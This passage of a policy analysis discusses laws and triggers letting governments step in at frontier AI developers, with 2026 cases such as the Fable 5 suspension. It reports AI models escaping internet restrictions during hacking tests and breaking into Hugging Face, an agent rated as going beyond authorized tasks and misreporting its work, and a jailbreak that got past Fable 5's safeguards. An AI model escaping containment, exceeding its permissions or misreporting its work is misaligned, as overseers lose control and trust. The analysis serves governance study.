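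This measure has to compare progress over several months, so the acceleration could be well under way before the trigger fires. The developer also has most of the evidence, such as how its researchers spend their time and which ideas came from a model. METR judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. The duty would apply only if the model shows this ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally give a model a task, so a developer could argue that even a fully automated research project was prompted and need not be reported.

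### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with certain safeguards off and no intended access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did much of the hacking, and Sol was also involved.

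Whether this would count as an incident depends on how each law treats tests, unreleased models and harm. The FRONTIER Act largely follows the definition in SB 53, a 2025 California law, as set out in the California State Assembly's analysis, but SB 53 requires physical harm in more cases.

| Law or bill | Are tests excluded? | Must loss of control cause harm? | Would it cover the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
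| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, all structured testing | No | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Only for deception, in tests designed to elicit it | Yes, death or injury | Perhaps, as deception |
| FRONTIER Act | Only for deception, in tests designed to elicit it | No | Probably, as a loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only if the test alone caused the behavior and it does not suggest similar behavior in ordinary use | No | Probably, if Commerce had designated the models |

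Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. The bill would still not cover the research model, which OpenAI did not offer to customers, but it might cover Sol.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors later cited the attack as an example of what the bill was meant to address. They could close the gap in the bill by excluding only events inside the test environment.

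The other three definitions lead to a report, not an order to stop. The commerce secretary would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act. The attack might support such a finding if it suggested that the models could cause more than $1 billion in damage next time.

Reporting deadlines matter too. The AI Incident Reporting Act gives a developer seven days to report an event once it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. If that period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, its report would have been due on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended.

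But a security tool had flagged suspicious activity earlier, on June 27, and OpenAI staff traced it to agents that were using a software service to exchange messages and move through the research network. The staff decided not to stop the test. If that activity had counted as an attempt to gain unauthorized access, a report would have been due by July 4, four days before the models in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

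Officials would also need a way to establish what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days that two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent at OpenAI. OpenAI let them in voluntarily. A step-in law would need to give investigators a legal right to that access and require the developer to preserve its records.

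### Designing the trigger

Mandatory triggers suit measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. If a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, the law could automatically require tighter security and an outside test. A takeover should require a written finding by a named official, because a mistake could do so much damage. To keep that official from waiting, the law could set a deadline for acting or explaining why not, as banking law does.

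A takeover should also normally require more than one kind of evidence. A test result combined with records of the model's behavior inside the company is stronger evidence than two similar tests, which may fail for the same reason. Emergencies would need an exception. If someone is in the middle of stealing the model's weights, for example, waiting for a second finding could make the takeover pointless.

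Staged bands would connect this evidence to the escalation ladder. One version could work as follows:

- **Compute or spending above a set line:** the developer reports its training plans and test results.
- **A positive test, or a danger that nobody can rule out:** the developer secures the weights and admits inspectors.
- **Confirmation from a second kind of evidence:** officials can suspend uses that lack adequate safeguards.
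- **Confirmed danger that the developer cannot or will not contain:** officials can step in to secure the weights and control access.

This would keep the state from taking over a developer just for training a very capable model. It would also have let OpenAI keep control of Astra if an independent evaluator had agreed that the safeguards were adequate.

The bands need to extend beyond what current models can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. Astra is already at the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework, which has no higher level for a much more dangerous successor.

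Findings should expire, as orders under the FRONTIER Act do, because defenses and safeguards change. Officials should also be able to raise or lower the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its compute and spending thresholds at least every two years, but lets officials raise them, not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, officials would need a new law to lower the threshold and cover those models. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary update its definitions every year, which is more flexible but gives one official more power over which companies the law covers.

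Congress should avoid naming a particular test in the law. ExploitBench could no longer measure progress once Astra had scored 100 percent, and OpenAI had a replacement ready within weeks. If the law described the dangerous capability and let an agency choose the tests, the agency could also replace a test that had become outdated.

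## Would AI firms act to avoid the trigger?

A developer that knows what would let the state step in can change its behavior to prevent it. Some changes serve the law's purpose, such as adding safeguards until there are no grounds for a takeover. Others leave the danger in place and make it harder for officials to see it or act on it.

| Effect | Response | Why a developer might do it | What it costs the developer | Rule that would counter or reward it |
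|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk | Slow or pause work | Gains time to fix the model | Sales, and part of its lead | Reward it with time to fix problems before a step-in |
| Reduces risk | Restrict access | Fewer people can misuse the model | Most of the market | Count it as a safeguard, if inspectors can check who has access |
| Reduces risk | Add safeguards | Removes the grounds for a takeover | Computing power, and some annoyed customers | Base the trigger on missing safeguards |
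| Changes the measurement | Test less thoroughly | Without a finding, officials can't act | Finds its own flaws late | Treat a missing test as a positive one |
| Changes the measurement | Divide a system | Each part scores below the threshold | Extra engineering, weaker performance | Test the parts together |
| Changes the measurement | Keep a model internal | Avoids rules that apply at release | Sales | Apply the trigger to internal use |
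| Changes the politics | Offer shares or access | Officials gain when the company does well | Profits and some independence | Separate shareholding from regulation |
| Changes the politics | Draft the rule | Gets definitions that suit its products | Lobbying, and promises it may regret | Publish drafts and let outsiders set thresholds |
| Changes the politics | Become indispensable | Makes a takeover too disruptive | Government customers' demands | Require a second supplier |
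| Removes the state's reach | Move abroad | Escapes the law | Staff, contracts and perhaps chips | Attach duties to sales and computing power |
| Removes the state's reach | Release the weights | Leaves the state nothing to secure | Most of what it could charge | Require notice before publication |

### How firms behave near other thresholds

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent staff, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing plan. Far more companies report 49 employees on their tax returns than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that these duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

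In their model, a manager compares the profit from stopping at 49 employees with the profit from growing and paying the extra cost. Suppose each employee costs €40,000 a year (an invented figure). At 55 employees, the duties would cost about €51,000 a year, so a company that could earn only €30,000 more by growing to that size stays at 49. A company that could earn €300,000 more by growing to 90 employees would grow, even though the duties would cost it about €83,000.

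Garicano and colleagues put the loss to France at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. *Size-dependent regulations* (2014), by François Gourio and Nicolas Roys, gives a much lower figure. It estimates that crossing the threshold costs a company about one year's average salary, paid once, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 percent, and that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent.

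The companies may be under-reporting their workforce rather than staying small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that the spike at 49 disappeared when employees were counted from payroll records instead of tax returns. The share of companies that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Companies with 50 or 51 employees tended to report 49.

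A wrong headcount on a tax return brings no tax penalty, but mistakes in payroll declarations can bring heavy fines. Under-reporting also seems to help companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies that had one, or were trying to elect one, rose from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the *declared* workforce passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had also used payroll data and got similar estimates of the cost. Their method depends mainly on how few companies there are at every size above 50, and less on the spike. So the economic cost is still disputed, but the spike looks mostly like false reporting.

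That is a bad sign for AI triggers, because developers also count their own training compute and run many of their own tests. A regulator could check the compute against records that are harder to falsify, such as cloud invoices, chip purchases and electricity bills. No such record exists for what a model can do, so outsiders have to test the model themselves.

US banks seem to have changed their actual behavior to stay below a regulatory threshold. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets faces examinations by a consumer regulator, a cap on debit card fees and annual stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the Act to 77 percent afterward. Among banks just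 below the threshold, the share that crossed it and stayed above it for a year fell from 15 to 7 percent. The neighboring size ranges showed no such shift.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the Act's thresholds also increased their lending more slowly. But Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch What They Do*, estimated the cost of the rules from how strongly banks clustered below the thresholds, and got much lower figures than the banks had reported. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the yearly cost was 0.52 percent of average profit, according to Columbia Business School. Officials should therefore be skeptical of developers' estimates of what a trigger would cost them.

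In 2019 regulators replaced one of these thresholds, a single line at $50 billion, with smaller steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that fewer banks then gathered just below $50 billion, and that banks grew past that size about twice as often. Some gathered just below $100 billion instead, and a few just below $250 billion. Five banks still crossed the $100 billion line after the change, compared with four before, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

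Small steps would also make sense for the escalation ladder. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in its next model is unlikely to stop short of a threshold that brings only reports and inspectors, but it has a much stronger reason to avoid one that brings public managers. The French and American thresholds show that firms respond to thresholds, but not how strongly a developer would respond to the prospect of losing control of its business.

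### Holding a model back

In 2026 two developers held back models they could have sold. No step-in right existed, so neither developer was avoiding one, but both cases show how hard it is to infer a motive from a safe decision.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access to a limited group of organizations, many of which build or maintain important software. It explained that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders needed time to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. It released a public version, Fable 5, only later, which fits that explanation.

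Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access to Mythos. A large model is expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone. Restricting access also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Anthropic may also have hoped to avoid government intervention after a serious attack. Limited access reduces misuse whatever the motive, so a regulator doesn't need to know which of these reasons mattered most.

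OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

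Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also carry on without permission. This would make it a worse product as well as a less safe one, since few companies want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI also had reputational reasons to pause, because the decision came after a summer of security incidents and a day before its developer conference.

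A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because another model had got around its internet restrictions on September 20. Monitoring flagged the behavior after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. A model can do damage before any customer uses it, so pausing tool use reduces a risk that shelving a release does not.

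A step-in law should avoid discouraging this kind of caution. If a developer reports a problem and pauses, officials could give it a fixed period to fix the problem before they can take over, as long as inspectors confirm that the work has stopped. Without that assurance, managers might fear that reporting a problem would prompt a state takeover.

### Changing the measurement

A capability trigger could discourage testing. If managers can lose control of their company because of a bad result, they have a reason to run easier tests, stop early or avoid trying to draw out the model's most dangerous capabilities. The developer then loses information it needs, and its customers or an attacker may discover a flaw first. But managers under pressure may accept that risk, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people.

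The law could treat a missing or superficial test as a positive result, at least for the lower rungs. The developer would then have to tighten security and admit inspectors until someone had tested the model properly. Penalties for hiding a result should be much harsher than the consequences of reporting one. These measures wouldn't fix the testing errors that remain when everyone is honest.

A developer could stay below a threshold more subtly by dividing a system into several models. Suppose one model finds flaws in software, a second writes code to exploit them, and a third plans attacks. Each might pass a test that the three would fail together. Dividing the system would take extra engineering and probably make the results slower and less reliable. Evaluators should therefore test the combination that a customer or employee could assemble, including software tools. They would also need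 to add up the training compute for all three models, because a developer could otherwise divide that too.

Some developers combine several models in one system for ordinary reasons, such as cost. If the rule depended on intent to evade, officials would have to distinguish these systems from those designed to avoid the trigger, whereas testing the whole system works whatever the reason for the design.

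A developer that keeps a model internal loses sales, but this matters less if the model speeds up the company's own research. Developers may therefore be most willing to keep their most capable models to themselves. The trigger should cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does, but officials would still need inspectors or whistleblowers to tell them that such a model exists.

### Changing the politics

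On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. CNBC estimated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (quoted in Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, 2026).

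OpenAI presented the idea as a way for citizens to share the gains from AI. CNBC reported that the company also wanted to defuse political pressure in Washington. Techdirt's Mike Masnick sees Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Kalash calls such a stake "political insurance" that may be cheaper than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a breakup.

If a takeover would destroy half of a company's value, giving away 5 percent as insurance roughly breaks even when it lowers the chance of a takeover by 10 percentage points. Probably few shareholders thought the chance was as high as 10 percent in July. If OpenAI was buying protection, it was more likely from taxes, lawsuits and regulation in general.

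Kalash would bar any company in which the public holds a stake from receiving antitrust immunity, liability waivers, preference in procurement or protection from safety regulation. For a step-in right, I would also give the officials who manage the shares no say in whether the state steps in. A takeover could sharply reduce the value of the public's holding, so those officials would have a strong reason to argue for delay.

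Developers can also influence the rule itself. Anthropic wrote the draft AEGIS Act, and on September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign. Each signatory promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

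Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The signatories said they wanted to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. They also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies may have wanted to repair their reputations after their agents broke into other companies' systems, or to weaken the case for a stricter law. They may equally have expected a law and wanted it to resemble what they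 already do.

A government that wanted a trigger could still use the Accord if a law made the outside auditors report to a regulator as well as to the company's board. The law could also stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

Developers could also influence how the trigger is defined. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If official usage counts every chatbot as super intelligence, the term is useless as a trigger for a takeover. Any law that relies on it needs its own definition, and developers will lobby over the wording.

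A developer can protect itself from a state takeover by selling to many hospitals, banks and military units, because a takeover becomes more disruptive as more of them depend on its model. This can happen through ordinary growth, without lobbying or a deliberate plan. Agencies could limit the effect by keeping a second supplier for critical work and regularly practicing switching to it.

### Leaving the state's reach

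Moving abroad is harder for a frontier developer than for most software companies. Its data centers can't move, many of its researchers won't want to, and it might lose American government contracts. A new host country might not have enough electricity, and the US government could block exports of the best chips to it. A small country could also find its own reasons to take control of the most valuable company on its territory.

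Model weights are much easier to move abroad than a company is. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A step-in law could require notice before a developer transfers such weights abroad. It could also impose duties on developers that sell in the American market, as the EU's AI Act does in Europe, or that use American chips or cloud services. These measures would not give officials physical control of a foreign company, but they would reduce the benefit of moving abroad.

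Publishing a model's weights puts it completely beyond the state's control. A developer might publish because it believes in open research or wants outside programmers to improve the model. But publishing gives up most of the revenue the model could earn, so a developer would seldom do it just to avoid a takeover that might never happen. Once a takeover looks certain, managers have less to lose by publishing, and could even threaten to do so to bargain with officials.

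A waiting period between notice and publication would give evaluators time to test the model. If they found a serious danger, officials would need the power to stop publication immediately, since an order after publication would come too late. These measures would restrict open research and raise free-speech claims in American courts, so they should apply only to models near a dangerous threshold.

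### Rushing to beat the trigger

A trigger can also lead a developer to release a model sooner. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a new model (the figures are invented). If it waits for an outside test, it estimates a 20 percent chance that officials will block the release, an expected loss of $2 billion. It could release the model before the law takes effect by spending another $500 million and cutting its own safety work. If the law exempts models already in use, rushing saves the company $1.5 billion on average, and the public gets a less carefully tested model.

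Something similar happened under the US Endangered Species Act. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that forest owners in North Carolina cut their pines earlier when protected woodpeckers lived nearby. The Act would have restricted logging once the birds moved in, which gave some owners a reason to cut down the habitat it was meant to protect.

The simplest remedy is to give no exemption to existing models. In the example, officials could still block the model after its release, so the firm would lose most of its reason to rush. It would still have some reason, because officials will hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use. Reporting and security duties that begin well before release would help reduce this remaining incentive.

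Notice periods create the same problem on a shorter timescale. A developer that learns on Monday that the state will step in on Friday has four days to finish training, copy the weights or publish them. But a takeover without a hearing would be unfair if the officials were wrong. A short freeze would deal with both concerns. The developer would keep control of the company but could not move the weights, release the model or continue training until officials had heard its case.

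### When only some developers are covered

A pause sets a developer back most when its competitors keep working. A developer with a four-month lead would still be one month ahead after a three-month pause, but two months behind after a six-month pause. If the same rule makes its competitors pause too, it keeps its four-month lead and has much less reason to avoid the trigger. This helps explain why Altman and Amodei both called for limits that apply to everyone, though such limits would also suit companies that are already ahead.

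Rules that cover only the largest companies help smaller ones. In the French model, Garicano and colleagues found that with flexible wages, profits at small companies rose by about 7 percent, because wages fell and the extra duties did not apply to them, while profits at large companies fell by more than 1 percent. A small AI developer outside the rules could similarly attract researchers and customers from a competitor whose model the state had suspended. If that developer was less careful, the trigger would have moved the danger to a company over which officials had less power.

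Revenue and spending thresholds shouldn't limit which companies are subject to a step-in. A small company with a model that can design a pathogen is at least as worrying as a large one. Most small companies would never come near the capability threshold, so including them would impose little burden.

No American law can require Chinese developers to pause. Trump told the September meeting that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. An official who believes this will be reluctant to disrupt the leading American lab, and the lab knows it. A limited step-in addresses this concern better than an order to stop. If officials only secure the weights and control access, training can continue, and a foreign competitor cannot catch up by stealing the model.

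## What happened when Washington acted without a set procedure in June 2026?

In June 2026 US officials forced two of the most capable AI models offline and persuaded another developer to hold back a third. They had no law written for the purpose and no published rule about when to act. Both measures count as suspending a model, the third rung of the escalation ladder, because officials neither took the weights nor ran the companies. The measures are still the best available evidence of how state intervention in AI works when it is improvised.

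### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking, and a small group of partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to help them defend their software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

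Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a crackdown.

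Officials were already worried about who had access to Anthropic's models. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had extended access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

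On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

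### Conflicting accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, publicly gave the administration's side (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Much of the other information comes from Anthropic or unnamed sources.

| Question | Public statements from the government's side | Anthropic's public account | Unnamed sources in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the order? | A trusted partner demonstrated a jailbreak | A report by Amazon researchers | Calls from Jassy and other executives |
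| How serious was the jailbreak? | It could help make a cyber weapon work | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same things | A group linked to China might have used it to reach Mythos |
| What warning did Anthropic get? | It refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The letter gave no details, and the evidence was only verbal | Hours of talks, then a 90-minute deadline by phone |
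| Why did the controls end? | Anthropic made security commitments | It added a new safeguard and expanded its work with the government | Industry criticism and fear of foreign competition |

Anthropic's claim about weaker models is the easiest to test. According to the Amazon report, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Those models included Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

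Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick gave no technical reasons in his letter, so outsiders had little evidence for the opposing view.

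### Why the letter was new

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that it was an "is informed" letter. Such letters usually concern particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, although one of the rules it cited is about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 advising that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members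 did not think existing law already covered it.

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question while the order was in force.

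### What had to change

Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. They settled for much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

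The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick's order treated as inadequate.

The June 30 letter also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

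Anthropic offered more in its announcement, including early access to powerful models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for testing and research. A law covering the first two rungs of the ladder might require similar support from every developer, but here the government obtained it from one company just after suspending that company's main product.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. A scale like this could become part of a trigger, but someone other than the developers would have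 to set the score at which officials act.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people could still use Opus 4.8 and other Claude models, which limited the disruption. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had the extra work of finding and redirecting every tool that called the model. They also had to check that no supplier was still sending requests to Fable 5, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised.

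Customers got little help from their contracts. A short outage usually entitles a customer to a credit, and a very long one may allow the customer to cancel. According to Spencer Fane, the 18-day outage fell between the two. The government had given these customers no notice, and the June 30 letter did nothing for them.

The harm to Anthropic is harder to establish. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* describes a share prospectus in which the company warns that similar restrictions could return and damage its reputation, but the article gives no figure for sales lost in June. For two weeks the order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been best placed to fix the jailbreak, from using the models.

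### The hold on GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to federal agencies before releasing them, and the government asked it not to make them public yet, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On June 26 OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

Officials called the arrangement voluntary, but Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Anthropic's models had been offline for less than two weeks at the time, so OpenAI had good reason to take such a warning seriously. It agreed to the delay but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

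CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source said on July 7 that the government had cleared the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

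This hold did less damage than the order against Anthropic because nobody lost a model they relied on and because OpenAI expected from the start that the hold would last only a few weeks. But if the White House is right that it made no decision, a company that objects to such a hold has no decision to appeal.

### Comparison with a step-in clause

An infrastructure contract settles most of the points below before anything goes wrong. In June officials settled them as they went along.

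| Part of a step-in clause | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | None published | None published |
| Notice | Reportedly 90 minutes, then a letter without details | Talks before the release |
| Evidence | Verbal at first, with joint review after the order | Government tests before the public release |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | All but about 20 companies at first |
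| Review | No appeal in the letters, though a customer sued | No formal decision to challenge |
| Cost | Anthropic and its customers | OpenAI and the customers who had to wait |
| Exit | A fix and commitments, with controls able to return | Tests and changes, with no published standard |

With no stated trigger, other developers had to guess which models the government would act on. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold of a sort, but it depends on a comparison with one company's product, and developers learned of it from an unnamed official. A few weeks later the White House maintained that no model needed permission. ARI, a policy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

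Vague triggers can also penalize developers for being candid about risks. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had made the legal case against itself by warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Other developers may decide to say less about what their next models can do.

The order was also broader than the problem. The jailbreak affected Fable 5, but the order also shut down Mythos 5, which trusted partners were using to find and repair flaws in important software. Partners in the United States waited two weeks to regain access, and those abroad waited longer. A procedure agreed beforehand could have required officials to suspend the affected model first and to exempt the staff needed to repair it.

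In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic itself supports letting officials block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The case for improvising

The government acted about a day after Jassy's call. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a full technical review could have given foreign hackers weeks to use it. Suspending a model is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Export law was also a natural place to look for an emergency power, since it has long covered software and other intangible technology, as Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*.

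The order lasted 18 days, well under the 45 that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. Sacks had written that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Officials seem to have learned from the experience, because they tested GPT-5.6 before its public release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have issued a provisional order just as quickly, but only after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably not have met that standard. Without a set procedure, Washington could act on weaker evidence. That could be useful when a finding is new and nobody can assess it overnight, but in this case it probably took a useful product away from millions of people because of a minor flaw.

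Circumstances also did a lot to bring about the quick ending. Both sides wanted a settlement, and Anthropic was rich and prominent enough to have senior engineers in Washington within two days. A smaller developer might have waited much longer. The danger was also easy to stop, because customers reached the models through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic also had an older model ready to replace them. If thieves had been copying the weights, or a model had been misbehaving inside the company, a letter about foreign users would have done very little.

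## Would the prospect of takeover deter investment?

Investors pay for a frontier model before anyone knows whether it will work or whether the state will take control of it. If they expect to lose their most successful models, they may invest less or put their money elsewhere. How strongly they react depends mainly on how likely a takeover is and how much they would get back.

### Once the money is spent

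Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment it can't recover, and the other then demands better terms. An investor who expects this will invest less, even in a project that would benefit both sides.

The economist Raymond Vernon described a version of the problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. A country that wants a copper mine needs a foreign company's money and expertise, so it offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it.

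Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and earns $200 million a year after running costs. If the government raises taxes by $150 million a year, the company will keep the mine open, because $50 million a year is better than nothing. But it would probably not have built the mine for a return of 5 percent.

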